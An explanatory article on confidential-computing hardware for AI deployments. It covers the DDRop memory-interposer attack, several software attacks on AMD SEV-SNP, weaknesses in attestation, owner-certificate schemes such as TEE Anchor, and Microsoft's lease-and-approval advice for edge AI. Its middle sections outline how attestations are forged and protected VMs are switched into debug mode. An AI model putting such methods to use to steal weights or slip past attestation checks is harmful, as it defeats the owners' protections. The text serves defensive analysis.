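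The vendors' reply is fairly convincing for a large data centre. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to carry the equipment in, attach it to a running server and get the results out, and several colleagues would probably notice. But the attack is cheap and fast, so nearly all the protection comes from the building's security. The engineer is more concerned about secret legal orders, because a provider that controls the firmware and the network can comply without anyone touching a memory module.

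Vendors exclude attackers with physical access from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. In a shop, factory or clinic, how much this matters depends on who the likely attacker is. A clinic that worries about burglars or a night-time contractor can lock the server room and check who goes in. But for a publisher that sends its private model weights to the clinic, the possible thief is the clinic itself, which owns the room and the server and could spend a whole weekend on an attack that took the researchers 15 minutes.

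The customer could forge an attestation to have the key to an encrypted model sent to an unprotected computer, without needing to copy the weights out of memory. A publisher that ships the same weights to 500 clinics loses control of them if just one clinic does this.

### Attacks disclosed in 2026

In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another physical attack in *DDRop* (2026). Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop uses a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

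DDRop stops selected writes from reaching memory. Suppose an address holds "inspection allowed" from an earlier job, and the processor tries to overwrite it with "inspection forbidden". If the second write never arrives, the old value still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, DDRop used missing writes to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations. The attack also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

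Three other attacks on AMD processors need no hardware at all, so guards and locks don't help:

- In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with the seed could presumably sign as a fully updated chip, which would defeat rules like WhatsApp's minimum patch level.
- *Mior* (2026), published in September, redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass although the memory protections were never set up, and a malicious hypervisor can then read the enclave or forge its attestations.
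- *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces they leave in the processor's cache.

AMD can't call these out of scope, because a malicious hypervisor is what SEV-SNP is for. It has given SKYFALL an official vulnerability number.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix for the physical attacks, since a fix would require redesigning the encryption engine, and the PC version of SGX that resisted such attacks disappeared partly because it was slow.

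### Proving who holds the machine

If a chip can't resist someone who has physical possession of it, users can at least ask who that person is, but ordinary attestation doesn't identify them. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine running the same approved software. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing.

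Sakurai's proposal uses the identifier that every such processor already has. With a hospital group as the owner, it would work like this:

1. The hospital's administrator reads the chip's identifier from a record that the chip maker has signed.
2. The hospital signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. A distant device carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in it matches one of the hospital's certificates.

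A forger who uses a key taken from a chip in a garage fails at the third step, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The hospital can also withdraw a server's certificate when it sells the server, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Several rival schemes exist. The drawbacks in the table are mostly Sakurai's, who has an interest in finding them.

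| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Only for cloud companies, and only on AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Only on Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre's operator, through a separate security chip or a software version of one | Adds another component to attack and 300 to 550 milliseconds |
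| Proof of Cloud | An alliance whose members can inspect the machine in person | Costly registration and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | The owner | So far a prototype |

In July, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) published *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft format for the signed statements in Intel's scheme. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers. Among the large clouds, Microsoft's Azure already provides signatures vouching for its machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google did not do so for its ordinary protected virtual machines, so its published firmware would produce the same attestation on a machine outside Google's data centres. Apple keeps its own ledger of the Google hardware that runs Private Cloud Compute,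 so it does not rely on Google to vouch for those machines.

All these schemes replace trust in the chip with trust in whoever guards it. That works for a patient who trusts the hospital, but it doesn't help the publisher in the earlier example, because the hospital's certificate would correctly show that the weights are going to the party the publisher fears.

### Microsoft's advice for AI on the customer's premises

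Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (4 September 2026) recommends two checks before anyone releases weights, keys or data to a customer's machine. The first uses attestation to check the system that will run the model. The second covers everything that shapes the model's behaviour, including weights, tool descriptions, agent definitions and search indexes, each of which should come with evidence of where it originated and which build system produced it. Both checks are needed because either the machine or the model could be compromised while the other is sound.

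The release works as a lease that expires if fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. Microsoft also wants ordinary software outside the model to approve each action. This software holds the credentials, permits only listed actions and limits how often the model can take them. A factory's model could then suggest opening a valve, but an irreversible step would need separate approval. Machines without an internet connection have to enforce all this locally, and should postpone risky operations if their hardware can't supply acceptable evidence.

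These measures help against malware, careless updates and prompt injection. They help much less against a customer with an interposer, since a forged attestation that obtained the lease would also renew it. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers may have physical access, and that confidential computing protects assets only within each platform's documented threat model. For threats outside that model, it says only: "Physical controls address what measurement cannot see." It doesn't specify which controls, or who should check them when the customer owns the building.

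How much the lease protects the publisher therefore depends on what the publisher releases. A stolen credential does limited damage if it permits only one kind of action and expires within the hour. But a customer who copies a model's weights once still has them after the lease expires. Until the hardware changes, a publisher that can't trust its customers' server rooms should send them only models whose theft it could tolerate.
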